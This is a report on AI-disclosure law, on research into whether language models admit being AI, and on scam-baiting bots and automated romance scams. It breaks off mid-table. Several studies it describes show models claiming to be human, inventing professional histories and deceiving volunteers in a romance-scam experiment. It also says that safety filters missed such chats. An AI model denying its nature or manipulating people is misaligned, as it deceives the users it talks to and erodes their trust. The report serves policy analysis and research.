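The obstacles are smaller outside the EU. Apate's bots for TPG work in Australia, so the Act doesn't cover them unless their use in the EU is foreseeable. American telephone law covers callers, so it doesn't apply to a bot that answers a scammer's call. However, a bot that phones the scammer back on a mobile appears to need the scammer's consent, like any other caller with an artificial voice. SB 1001 doesn't apply because a baiting bot isn't trying to sell anything or win votes.

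### A criminal's bot

A criminal who runs a scam bot is already breaking more serious laws and will ignore the duty to disclose. That duty may still bind the company that supplied the software. If the criminal rents a commercial voice agent, the vendor is the provider and has to build in disclosure.

A criminal who builds a bot from a freely downloadable model becomes the provider. The model's developer has no duty under Article 50, which covers AI systems but not the models inside them. The Commission only encourages model developers to help with disclosure. The victim's last protection is then that the model may answer truthfully when asked what it is.

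### How often models disclose that they are AI

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly tested whether models disclose that they are AI. Models with no assigned role usually do, but far fewer do so reliably when playing a person, and almost none do when the operator forbids it.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models whether they were AI, using 20 phrasings of the question under 35 sets of instructions. Most models said they were AI nearly every time when told only to be a helpful assistant. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut the disclosure rate to under 50% for most models, and an instruction never to mention AI cut it to under 1.5% for all of them.

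*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models with questions that real people had written or spoken in five languages. The models played roles such as a bank's service agent, and their instructions did not mention disclosure. When asked directly, the 17 text models disclosed that they were AI at rates from 8% to 92%, and the six speech models did so at rates from 10% to 57%.

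| Text model | Disclosed when asked directly |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |

Google's models had among the lowest disclosure rates in both text and speech. Across all models tested, about 45% of answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI, 35% claimed it was human, and the rest avoided the question. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so an operator who tries "Are you a bot?" a few times learns little about how the bot will answer real callers.

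The researchers then took the three best text models and the three best speech models and varied their instructions. These six models disclosed that they were AI 75 to 91% of the time with no role, and 52 to 78% of the time with a role. Adding "Never say you are AI" reduced the rate to between 3 and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% to under 5%.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 downloadable models posing as experts indirect questions, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. Models without a persona acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers, compared with 60% for those posing as financial advisers and 24% for those posing as neurosurgeons. Some described attending medical school and performing operations for years. This is a poor result for advice services, where the Commission sees a higher risk that people will be misled.

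The lowest disclosure rate comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with instructions written for a romance scam. The researchers asked each model five plain questions, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

These results cover models up to early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the variation between models from the same company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, suggests that disclosure depends on training choices and doesn't simply improve with capability. Diep also found that model size was a poor predictor of how often a model disclosed.

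### Making the notice reliable

An honest operator shouldn't leave disclosure to the language model. The phone system can play a fixed opening, and a website can show a fixed first message and a permanent label near the text box.

The Commission's May draft only encouraged providers to make sure that a bot discloses what it is when asked, but the final text requires it. An explicit instruction helps but doesn't ensure disclosure. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, disclosure rose from 23% to 67%, while a general order to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%. Gausen and colleagues found that disclosure stayed below 25% when an instruction to disclose conflicted with an order to hide. A separate filter that recognises identity questions and supplies a fixed answer doesn't depend on how the model resolves that conflict,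 although it can miss unusual wordings.

A small failure rate can still lead to large fines. Suppose 500 callers a year ask a company's bot whether it is human, and it discloses 92% of the time, the best rate in *RealityTest*. Forty callers would get a false or evasive answer. In Utah, fines of up to $2,500 per violation could then total $100,000, unless the bot had identified itself at the start of each call and throughout. Operators can test for this before launch with the 573 direct written questions the researchers have published in five languages.

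The Commission recommends repeating a spoken notice in longer calls, especially after an interruption or when the AI system changes role, such as from answering questions to taking payment. It also warns that people stop noticing these messages when there are too many. A reasonable schedule for a service call is to give the notice at the opening, when a new voice joins, when the task changes and in response to any question about identity.

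The operator can add a machine-readable notice for software like a customer's assistant, such as a signed message with a link to an agent card. This supplements the notice for people but can't replace it. Google has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The code covers marks in generated content and labels on deep fakes, so signing it doesn't show that a bot properly tells callers what it is.

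### What disclosure costs the operator

Operators that disclose their bots may lose business. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from bots or from people. Bots that did not disclose sold as much as proficient salespeople. When the bot disclosed at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less sympathetic.

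The figure probably overstates the loss for most operators today. The loss was smaller among customers who had already used AI, and many more people have now done so. The figure also comes from sales calls, whereas a customer who rings about a refund has a reason to stay on the line. The loss was also smaller when the bot disclosed later in the call, but operators in the EU can't delay disclosure. But more recent experience, such as Meta's with its phone assistant, suggests the problem persists.

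A company that depends on sales calls can gain more by hiding its bot than it would lose to a fine. The firm with a turnover of €4 million, for example, faces a fine of at most €120,000. Suppose its undisclosed bot brings in €1 million of sales a year, and disclosure would cut that by 80%. If the firm's profit margin is above 15%, hiding the bot earns it more in one year than the largest fine.

### The objection that only honest operators comply

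A disclosure duty that bound only honest companies would still resolve most uncertainty about whether the other party is a machine, because most of that uncertainty doesn't come from scams. *RealityTest* collected 356 accounts of people who had been unsure whether they were dealing with a machine. Of these, 302 involved ordinary services and 47 involved deception such as dating fraud or financial scams. The true share of deception is probably lower, because the study deliberately searched Reddit for more serious cases. The duty can still seem to penalise the wrong people if honest companies lose sales by disclosing and scammers ignore the rule. This objection is largely correct about scams, which do more harm per case.

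The EU can also fine a vendor of voice agents if its product lets customers hide that the speaker is a machine. Vendors are easier to find and fine than criminals, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to check who their customers are. Vendor liability does not stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a rented computer.

Disclosure duties may also make cases easier to prove. To prove fraud, a prosecutor has to show that someone intended to deceive and gain by it. Under the AI Act, a recording in which a machine claims to be human is strong evidence of a breach. But the authorities still have to find the operator and collect the fine, and American authorities have a poor record of doing so with illegal robocalls.

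Websites and telephone companies could enforce disclosure faster than a court by closing the accounts of bots that hide what they are. According to the Commission, the AI Act does not make companies responsible for AI content they only carry for others. Its non-binding guidelines only encourage these companies to preserve labels and help people detect such content. A platform that wants to go further has to require disclosure in its own terms and identify the bots that don't comply, which it will sometimes get wrong.

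Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks directly, whatever the operator's instructions. A scammer can leave a label off a website but can't as easily remove trained behavior from a model that runs on the developer's computers. The researchers considered a standard phrase that would always trigger disclosure but rejected it, partly because attackers would know which response to train away. In their results, one sentence of instructions was enough to stop current models from disclosing.

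Even a model that always disclosed would help only people who ask. In *RealityTest*, participants asked directly whether they were dealing with an AI in just 31% of their messages, although they had been told to find out. The rate was even lower in the scam and dating scenarios. *RealityTest* suggests that people on dating apps hesitate to ask because the question might offend a real match.

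## Running a bot that keeps scammers talking

Scammers are less shy than dating-app users about asking whether the other party is real. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, describe Chatterbox, a system whose invented people chat with scammers on social media. In most of its conversations the scammer probed at some point, in one case by asking outright, "are you a real person?" A scam-baiting bot has to survive that question. (Whether its operator may lawfully hide the answer depends on the country.)

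Running such a bot involves five tasks. The operator connects a scammer with the bot, and the bot passes for a victim. The bot then steers the scammer towards details that normally only a paying victim would see, above all the mule account that will receive the money. The operator sends these details to somebody who can act on them, and finally decides when to stop. Early programs attempted only the first two tasks.

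### From recorded loops to tracked conversations

Lenny is a program that plays recordings of a confused older man. Each time the caller falls silent, it plays the next recording, whatever the caller said. *Beyond the Prank* (Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found telemarketers stayed on the line with Lenny for more than ten minutes on average. The paper also reports interviews with 17 volunteers who bait scammers, one of whom said that scammers now catch on to Lenny very quickly.

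In 2017 the New Zealand internet safety group Netsafe launched Re:Scam, which used templates to answer scam emails. Netsafe closed it later that year. MISSA, from 2020, used an early language model fine-tuned on one scam, in which the caller pretends to be from Amazon. The model learned that scam so thoroughly that it brought up the details in unrelated conversations.

Newer language models can answer any story without special training, but they drift. Some forget that they are supposed to be collecting information, and others ask for it so insistently that the scammer notices. Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues, in *Puppeteer*, tackled this by having a separate program keep track of the conversation and tell the model what to do next. Each turn has four steps:

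1. Puppeteer sorts the scammer's message into six kinds of move, such as asking for information, offering help or refusing, and gives each kind a probability.
2. It updates its estimate of how the request for a phone number or address is going.
3. It picks an instruction that suits this state, for example to ask again, to propose an alternative or to make small talk with a few typing errors.
4. GPT-3.5 writes one sentence that follows the instruction, using the last eight turns as context.

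In the second step, when the scammer has not given the information, the new score for each state s is

score(s) = (1 − m) × P(s) + m × I(s)

Here P(s) is the state's previous probability, I(s) is the probability that the latest message was the kind of move that matches the state, and m is the highest of these I values. Dividing by the total turns the scores back into probabilities. The clearer the latest message is, the more it counts relative to the history. In the researchers' example, the bot asks for a phone number and the scammer asks for the victim's number instead. The program gives an 88% probability that this is a request for information, and the probability of the matching state rises from 0.19 to 0.67.

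Fixed rules keep the bot from nagging. It may press for information at most twice in a row before it has to chat, unless the scammer has just revealed something. After 12 turns without progress, it offers a piece of invented personal data to encourage the scammer to share something in return. If that fails, it just chats until the scammer leaves.

Charnsethikul and colleagues paid volunteers $3 each to play scammers, 22 for each version of the test, without telling them beforehand that the victim was a bot. In an Amazon scenario, 16 of the 22 (73%) thought Puppeteer was human, against 12 for GPT-3.5 with a fixed prompt. In a gift-card scenario, 14 thought Puppeteer was human, against 8 for GPT-3.5. A difference of four people out of 22 could easily be chance, but the combined result, 30 against 20 out of 44, is harder to dismiss. In the Amazon scenario, Puppeteer obtained eight phone numbers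 and the plain model nine, so the paper's claim that Puppeteer did better on every measure is not quite right. The volunteers had only a made-up profile to protect, so what they revealed is weak evidence of what criminals would reveal.

### Finding the scammer, or being found

Two later projects dealt with real scammers but started the conversations differently. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studied an email system that writes first. Its operators collected addresses from spam traps and other scam-baiting platforms, and the system wrote to 2,638 of them as ten invented victims. Fewer than half replied, and about half of those that didn't had already stopped working, so a list of scammers' contacts goes out of date quickly. Opening messages that got a reply averaged 226 characters, compared with 551 for those that didn't.

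Chatterbox waits for scammers to write first. Its 37 personas had accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky. Software reposted and liked trending posts to make the accounts look active, and it followed back anyone who followed them, which let strangers send direct messages. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the researchers talked with 568 of them.

Telephone companies such as TPG can get scam calls more easily, because scammers already call their customers and the company only has to divert the calls. Apate also plants decoy numbers for scammers to find, and its text bots look for scammers in online forums and groups.

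| | Email system | Chatterbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes contact | The bot writes to a known scam address | The scammer writes to a persona |
| Length of trial | 154 days | 7 weeks |
| Scale | 2,638 addresses, 18,797 messages | 4,725 accounts made contact, 568 got a conversation |
| Average conversation | 13 messages over 10.6 days, if the scammer replied | 44 messages over 7.8 days, counting only those of ten turns or more |
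| Payment details | Mule account in 18% of all attempts | Cryptocurrency address in 2.9%, Cash App account in 3.7% |
| Human checks | A person read every message before it went out | A person approved the first ten exchanges, then checked at least every ten messages from the scammer |

The averages for Chatterbox would be lower if they included the conversations that fizzled out early. One conversation lasted 46 days.

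### Staying in character

Each Chatterbox persona has a fixed age, job, family and financial position, plus rules for how to talk. In the pilot, the model wished scammers good morning in the evening and ignored gaps of several days, so the researchers gave it the persona's local time with every message, working hours to respect, and an instruction to apologise after a long silence. OpenAI's models and Llama 3 often refused to give out personal details, even invented ones, or wrote at such length that some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers switched to DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi K2.

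One in five conversations included a request for a selfie. The team had prepared four pictures of each persona by replacing the face in a candid photograph with a synthetic one and then generating more poses of the same invented person. A staff member had to approve each picture before it went out.

Most scammers also wanted to move to another app, usually WhatsApp. Because phones are expensive, the personas shared eight WhatsApp accounts, and two personas named Alex could have the same number. The bot always asked for the scammer's number and sent the first message, so the system could match the scammer to the right Alex. Chatterbox's language model cost about $2 a day to run, so the staff who check its messages are more likely to limit its size.

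The volunteers whom Alsyefi and colleagues interviewed face stricter checks. They bait technical support scammers, who pretend to work for a company such as Microsoft and ask for control of the victim's computer. Scammers in this trade screen their callers, and a voice bot that rang them would have to get past the same obstacles:

- Call centres may ignore numbers from free internet phone services such as Google Voice.
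- The scammer may ask for a postcode and hang up if it doesn't fit the phone number.
- The fake virus warning that brings in victims can show a code, which the caller has to read out.
- Once connected, scammers look for signs that the computer is a simulated one. One volunteer added a fake webcam, because a laptop without a camera arouses suspicion.
- Cheap voice changers sound metallic, and scammers have heard the same "old lady voice" many times.

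Volunteers keep a sheet of details for each persona so that the birthday and address stay the same from call to call. Software can do this better than people. Getting the code from the pop-up is harder, since the bot has to find the live scam page before it calls.

### Getting to the account number

Chatterbox's instructions give it the persona of a beginner who is eager to make money and bad with technology. When the scammer proposes a way to pay, the bot asks for the exact account or address. It then claims that it forgot its password or that its phone is full, so the scammer has to offer another way to pay, which reveals another account. The bot refuses gift cards because bank and cryptocurrency transfers are easier to trace.

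Scammers who practise "pig butchering" build a friendship or romance for weeks before mentioning an investment, and they typically revealed a cryptocurrency address or payment account only after 70 messages or more. Spammers who write about an inheritance want money sooner, and the email system's successful conversations produced an account after a median of eight turns, or 3.3 days.

Siadati and colleagues report that the email system succeeded in 32% of the conversations in which the scammer replied, but they count those conversations inconsistently. They report 466 disclosures. In most of the paper, the number of scammers who replied is 1,285, which would make the rate 36%. In another passage, 1,170 of the 2,638 attempts got no reply and 1,468 did, which gives the published 32%. In a third passage, they give the number of disclosures as 509. The success rate across all attempts, about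 18%, is a safer number for someone planning a similar system, who has to pay for the failures too.

In the last 34 days, staff could edit the model's drafts, and they sent 69% unchanged. Conversations that yielded an account in this period took 3.8 days on average to do so, compared with 8.9 days when nobody edited. Part of that difference may come from the short period, which left little time for slow scammers to give in. The share of attempts that yielded an account was about the same, at 17% with editing and 18% without, so editing seems at most to have made the process faster. Even without editing, the system sent about 20 messages, each read by a person, for every conversation that yielded an account.

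Human baiters can go further and pretend to pay. They have built fake banking sites with balances, transfers and login codes, and a scammer who sees a payment "fail" may supply a second account. One volunteer pretends to drive to a shop for gift cards, playing traffic noise and then voicing the shop assistant. Alsyefi and colleagues suggest that automated systems use fake banking sites too.

### Handing it over and hanging up

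An account number is useful only until the scammers abandon the account. The operators of the email system shared what they learned with the authorities and banks, partly through FS-ISAC, which financial companies use to exchange warnings. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia feeds Apate's information into its fraud controls almost immediately, according to Zhang Yaqi's *假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！把“反诈”做成一门生意*.

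Volunteers have a harder time getting banks to act. Some know people in banks' anti-money-laundering departments, but one who called a bank with a scammer's account details was told "I don't know what to do with this." Police need weeks or months to force a bank to act. An operator should therefore agree in advance with a named team at each bank on what it will send and how quickly the team will review it.

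Chatterbox passed nothing on in this way. The researchers wanted transcripts, and they avoided identifying any individual scammer to satisfy their university's ethics board. Spokoyny and Vogler have since co-founded the company BeeSafe, according to Huge Magazine (2026). Y Combinator's *BeeSafe AI* says the company uses undercover bots to expose scammers' infrastructure, so the two have a commercial interest in the idea.

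About half of the volunteers stop replying once they have what they wanted, and a bot should do the same. Others enjoy revealing the trick, but that warns the scammer to stop using the account, possibly before the bank has looked at it. If the scammer stops replying, the operator can close the conversation after 28 days, since only one in twenty conversations in the email study was still active by then.

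### Apate's totals, divided by the number of conversations

Apate's 2.5 million conversations have wasted 17 years of scammers' time, according to company figures that Lacsina reported. That is 3.6 minutes per conversation, about a third as long as Lenny kept telemarketers talking. The average for diverted calls looks even shorter, at about half a minute. GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025), a case study by the mobile operators' trade association, credits the project with more than 280,000 diverted TPG calls and more than 100 days of wasted time.

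Earlier researchers who called technical support scammers took about 17 minutes on average to reach the request for payment, so a typical Apate conversation must end long before that. But an average can hide a useful minority of longer conversations. If one conversation in ten lasted half an hour and the rest 40 seconds, the average would still be 3.6 minutes. The longest Apate conversation lasted 54 minutes. Ziniu News's *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (2026) reports a yield of over 250,000 pieces of information, including account numbers, wallet addresses and malicious websites. That is one for every ten conversations, though some conversations presumably supplied several. It adds that no independent auditor has checked the company's numbers.

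GSMA also estimates, using a method from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, that the bot prevented more than $7.6 million in losses, which is $27 per call. Any such estimate has to assume how many of the callers would otherwise have found a victim. More importantly, TPG could have protected the same customers by blocking the calls. The bot's only extra benefits are the information it collects and the scammers' lost time, which is just half a minute per call.

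The information may also improve blocking. TPG used what it learned from diverted calls to refine its filters, according to GSMA's *Apate.ai*, the web version of the case study.

### Why the bank's 76% does not belong to the bots

The timing makes it doubtful that Apate caused the 76% fall in customers' scam losses that the Commonwealth Bank reported, though some coverage credits the company, for example SETN's *詐騙損失跌76％！AI裝受害者「浪費詐團17年」*. As Zhang explains, the bank compared the second half of its 2025 financial year with a peak in the first half of its 2023 financial year, which ended in December 2022. The bots were still a university project in June 2023, when Macquarie University's *Scamming the scammers* described researchers training them on recorded calls, emails and chat logs. Apate became a company in 2024.

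The bank also introduced other protections over the same period, and in its 2025 financial year it spent more than A$900 million on fighting fraud, scams, financial crime and cyber threats. Reported scam losses were also falling across Australia, to A$2.03 billion in 2024, 25.9% less than in 2023, according to *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots* from Australia's Economic Accelerator. Some of the fall in the bank's losses may also come from measuring against the worst half-year, since losses would probably have dropped from that peak anyway.

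The bots may still have helped reduce losses. The bank confirms that it uses their information, and the National Anti-Scam Centre partly credits efforts of this kind for the national decline. Measuring the bots' contribution would require comparing the bank with a similar one that lacked them, or withholding their information for some types of scam and checking whether those losses fell more slowly.

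### What can go wrong

The bot may be talking to someone who isn't a scammer. GSMA reports 98% accuracy for scam detection in the TPG project but doesn't explain what the percentage measures. If it means that 98% of diverted calls were scams, then about 5,600 of the first 280,000 were not. One of these might be a clinic calling from an unfamiliar number. The bot would hold up the clinic with questions, and the patient would never get the message. The phone company needs a way to find these calls and take their numbers off the diversion list. For instance, staff could listen to calls in which the caller never asked for money, access or personal details.

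Chatterbox's designers guarded against this by never having the bot write first. Staff read the start of every conversation and ended any that did not clearly look like a scam, and the bot never wrote again to someone who had stopped replying. Volunteers use forums that verify scammers' numbers before anyone calls. Alsyefi and colleagues advise leaving this check to people even when software does the rest.

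The bot may also give away real people's data. An invented address can turn out to be somebody's home, so one volunteer checks each address before using it. Chatterbox's designers combined common first and last names with large cities, so that no persona would match one identifiable person. The danger is greater when a bot takes over a real person's conversation. *AI-in-the-Loop*, by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, describes a system that watches a user's chats for scams and, with the user's consent, starts answering in their place. One threshold triggers the alert, a second determines whether it is still safe to continue, and a third blocks replies that might expose personal information. Stricter filters leaked less but shortened conversations. The strict setting seems right, because a leak would harm the user more than wasting the scammer's time would help. Diverted calls carry a similar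 risk, because the scammer dialled a real customer and may already know that customer's name, which the bot shouldn't confirm.

A bot that sends pictures or money can help the scammer. Even a small real payment would fund the crime, and a scammer can reuse a victim's photograph in the next fake profile. Synthetic faces at least protect real people from this, provided somebody checks that the faces don't resemble anyone real, as the Chatterbox team did.

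A bot can also give itself away by repeating phrases. The email system kept making the same requests, such as "let me know where to send the money", across many conversations, and scammers who share information could search for those phrases. Several volunteers said that scammers watch scam-baiting videos and have become warier. An operator should vary the bot's wording and check its outgoing messages for repeated phrases.

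A scammer who recognises the bot could give it the bank account details of somebody he dislikes, and a bank that froze reported accounts automatically would then lock that person out. People also invent details without malice. Charnsethikul and colleagues told their volunteers to stick to the profile they had been given, yet in the gift-card scenario five of the 15 who gave Puppeteer an address gave a false one. Banks should respond to a report by reviewing the account's transactions.

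### Time, accounts and losses

The time scammers waste is the easiest result to count, and they mind losing it. Some who wrote to Chatterbox used the word "alaye", a codeword that helps Nigerian scammers recognise each other and avoid wasting effort. The bot replied that it didn't know the word, as a real victim would have.

Using time as a target, though, rewards the wrong behaviour, since a bot that already has the account number would score better by chatting for another week. Time is also useful as a measure only if the bot is taking up a person's working hours, which may not be true when the scammer uses a bot too. Human scammers may also be working against their will. Spokoyny and colleagues cite evidence that much of the labour behind pig butchering comes from victims of human trafficking, whom the gangs force to work. That makes it uncomfortable that the dashboard Apate's founder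 described to Marketplace has a milestone for the ten-millionth F-word from a scammer.

Reported accounts are a better measure, but they have to be counted carefully. The email system's 466 successes are conversations, and several may have led to the same account. One volunteer collected about 73 bank accounts from a single scammer, which that method would count as one success. Some volunteers say scammers are also moving from mule accounts to cryptocurrency. A bank cannot close a cryptocurrency wallet, but it can warn customers who try to buy coins and send them to one.

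Prevented losses matter most and are the hardest to observe. A telephone company could measure part of them by diverting a random half of its suspicious calls to the bot, blocking the other half, and comparing how many other customers each group of callers reached in the following days. More simply, a bank can check its own records for each account a bot reports, to see whether it already knew about the account and whether it acted before the first victim's money arrived.

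## When the scammer is also a bot

Many people still work as scammers, although software does a growing share of their work. If scammers automate the rest, wasting their time will achieve much less, and uncovering their mule accounts will matter more. Two research groups have modelled conversations between machines. Most of the numbers in their models are assumptions, so the models are mainly useful for showing which costs decide the outcome.

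### How much of the work software does

The best evidence from inside the trade is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams that includes interviews with 145 insiders of Southeast Asian scam compounds between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

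The insiders described three stages. Workers first look for targets, often with a message that seems to have reached the wrong number, and then spend weeks or months building trust. Senior staff then take over and persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment platform. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of scripted text messages.

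The researchers also asked about AI from late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a translation, a more polished version of their own draft, or a complete reply. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described further automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None reported full automation of a scam, or even of its trust-building stage. They said this was because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

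Specialised software now lets one worker reach a huge number of people. AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a Singaporean woman called Ella. He said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month. He told AP that "everyone is a robot there," apparently referring to the workers.

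C4ADS (2026), a non-profit security research group that worked with AP, examined two software packages that scammers use. One of them manages messages on 15 platforms, generates replies automatically and helps workers pass a victim to a colleague. The packages also have legitimate uses. AP reported that scammers who bought them took in tens of millions of dollars.

The clearest case of a bot dealing with victims by itself is the scam that OpenAI named Date Bait in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Social media adverts led Indonesian men to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and sent them on to Telegram. There, automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT shared the conversation until a "mentor" pressed the victim to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks. OpenAI called this combination unusual. OpenAI's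 *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, whose workers used ChatGPT to create personas and to write and translate messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new methods around it.

These sources probably miss some of the most automated scams. A scam that runs on a downloaded model has few workers to interview and no OpenAI account to ban. Apate's founder has said that its bots sometimes reach a scammer's bot, but only in a minority of calls. Most scammers therefore still seem to be people with powerful tools, but nobody has published a reliable count.

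### A week of messages from an AI partner

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* also tested whether software could take over the trust-building stage. The researchers recruited 36 volunteers, mainly through a university, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Four took part in a pilot and ten dropped out, leaving 22. For seven days, each of them texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent.

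The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. Other software delayed the agent's replies, sometimes by minutes, split them into short messages and added small typing errors. It also kept the agent offline at night and restarted the conversation after a long silence, unless the volunteer had said goodbye.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (four people). The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it most of their messages.

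However, the human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The AI had also prepared for its request two days earlier by mentioning that it was helping a friend improve the app. The choice of app or this preparation may explain part of the gap.

The sample is also small. Because the same 22 people answered both requests, the test should compare those who installed only the AI's app with those who installed only the human's. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If one of them did not, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance rises from 3% to 7%.

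The human partners had six hours of training and did this as part of their regular university jobs, so experienced scammers might have done better. Unlike real targets, the volunteers had also agreed to chat every day. The experiment shows that software from 2025 could keep up a friendly relationship for a week, but it is weaker evidence that software does this better than a professional scammer.

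The AI's mistakes seldom exposed it. When it forgot one volunteer's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and that was enough to avoid suspicion. Another volunteer asked whether the partner was using AI and accepted the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it, so most had noticed something but explained it away at the time.

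Model vendors would also struggle to recognise such a bot from its messages. The researchers generated 250 week-long romance-scam conversations that stopped before any request for money, and ran them through three standard content filters. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% and the others 2% or less, and every flag was for an innocent remark. One of the three, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had caught 97.6% of fake tax scams, which contain open threats. A friendly chat contains nothing harmful for a filter to detect, and the worker who later asks for the money may not be using a model.

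### Time becomes cheap, but accounts don't

Yao and colleagues argue that baiting bots can make crime less efficient by absorbing criminals' attention. This depends on attention being scarce. A baiting bot that took up one of Koorimannil's 100 chats would have wasted about 1% of his shift. A scammer using a bot would waste only some computing. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) estimate that a baiting bot running on the inexpensive Chinese model DeepSeek costs $0.10 to $0.30 per phone conversation. A scammer with similar software would presumably pay about the same, so if the two bots talked all day, the baiting operator would lose about as much money as the scammer.

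Other parts of a scam stay expensive even when a bot does the chatting. A scammer still needs accounts to receive the money and has to replace each one that a bank freezes. Profiles on dating sites and social media, often set up with someone's identity documents, cost $70 to $100 according to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. The senior staff who handle the last stage are scarce, and insiders considered that stage too important to leave to software. A baiting bot therefore costs the scammers almost nothing if it spends a week with a chatbot receptionist, but if it is still in the conversation at the handover, it occupies their most skilled people and is close to learning where they want the money sent.

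### A game between two bots

Satyam and colleagues turned this contest into a Bayesian game, a model in which a player has to act without knowing what kind of opponent it faces. The simulated scammer may be dealing with a victim or a baiting bot. The conversation moves through four stages:

1. The scammer builds trust.
2. The scammer introduces the story, such as a problem with the target's account.
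3. The scammer asks for money.
4. The scammer reveals where to send it, which is what the baiting bot is after.

The scammer can abandon the conversation at any stage. The conversation can also break down if the scammer becomes suspicious in the last stage.

The next table shows how often victims and baiting bots produce each of the three signals, and how each signal changes the scammer's belief.

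| Signal | Probability from a victim | Probability from a baiting bot | Effect on the odds that the target is a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% | Multiplied by 3.5 |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% | Halved |
| Red | 5% | 30% | Divided by 6 |

Suppose 30% of targets are bots, so the scammer starts with a 70% probability that its target is human. A green signal raises this to 89%, a yellow one lowers it to 54%, and a red one lowers it to 28%. Satyam and colleagues wanted each signal to be only weakly informative, but a single red one raises the probability of a bot from 30% to 72%.

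The belief determines how fast the conversation advances. If the scammer believes with probability p that the target is a victim, its chance of moving from the first stage to the second in a given turn is

1 / (1 + e^(−5(p − 0.4)))

This is 82% when p is 0.70 and 35% when p is 0.28. After a request for money, a compliant reply makes the scammer 1.5 times as likely to reveal the account, while a stalling reply halves the chance. A bot that stalls is therefore less likely ever to see an account number.

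Once the scammer is ready to share payment details, a bot gets them 85% of the time if it asks for them directly and 30% of the time if it doesn't ask. But asking directly produces more red signals.

The game's payoffs are in points:

| Event | Scammer | Baiting bot |
|---|---|---|
| One turn between scammer and bot | −5 | +3 |
| One turn between scammer and victim | 0 | Not involved |
| Victim pays | +100 | Not involved |
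| Scammer abandons the conversation | −20 | 0 |
| Bot obtains payment details | 0 | +150 |

A computer then searches for a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own, and simulates 2,000 conversations for each setting.

### How many bots would make scamming unprofitable

In the basic setting, where 30% of targets are bots, the scammer earns an average of 52.92 points from each victim and loses 32.33 to each bot. If bots make up a share ρ of targets, the average result per conversation is

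52.92 × (1 − ρ) − 32.33 × ρ

This reaches zero when ρ = 52.92 / (52.92 + 32.33), or about 62%. In the simulation, the break-even point is slightly lower, between 55% and 60%. The hand calculation keeps the two averages fixed, whereas in the simulation both sides choose new strategies for each share of bots. A scammer that expects more bots loses points by abandoning more conversations, and at very high bot shares it also gets money from fewer of the real victims.

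The threshold depends on two unrealistic numbers. More than half of the simulated victims pay, which is far more than a scammer who contacts strangers in bulk could expect. Each turn with a bot costs the scammer 5% of a successful payment. If a typical payment were $1,000, that would be $50 per turn, while a whole conversation with a real bot costs cents. A realistic payment rate would lower the threshold, and a realistic cost per turn would raise it. Satyam and colleagues present the threshold as a property of the model and warn against reading it as a forecast.

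Under these payoffs, the scammer surprisingly loses nothing in a conversation where the bot obtains the payment details. The 32.33 points it loses to the average bot come entirely from wasting turns and abandoning conversations, and automation makes wasted turns less of a burden for the scammer.

When Satyam and colleagues made the bots better at imitating victims, the share of bot conversations that yielded an account rose from 22.9% to 51.8%, but the scammer's average payoff also rose, from 14.81 to 20.05.

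A rough calculation shows how much the price of an account matters. In the basic setting, 22.9% of conversations with a bot yield payment details. Suppose the scammer has to pay M points for each replacement account, and a conversation with a bot costs it C points. The break-even share is then

52.92 / (52.92 + C + 0.229 × M)

| | Replacing an account is free | Replacing an account costs one payment (100 points) |
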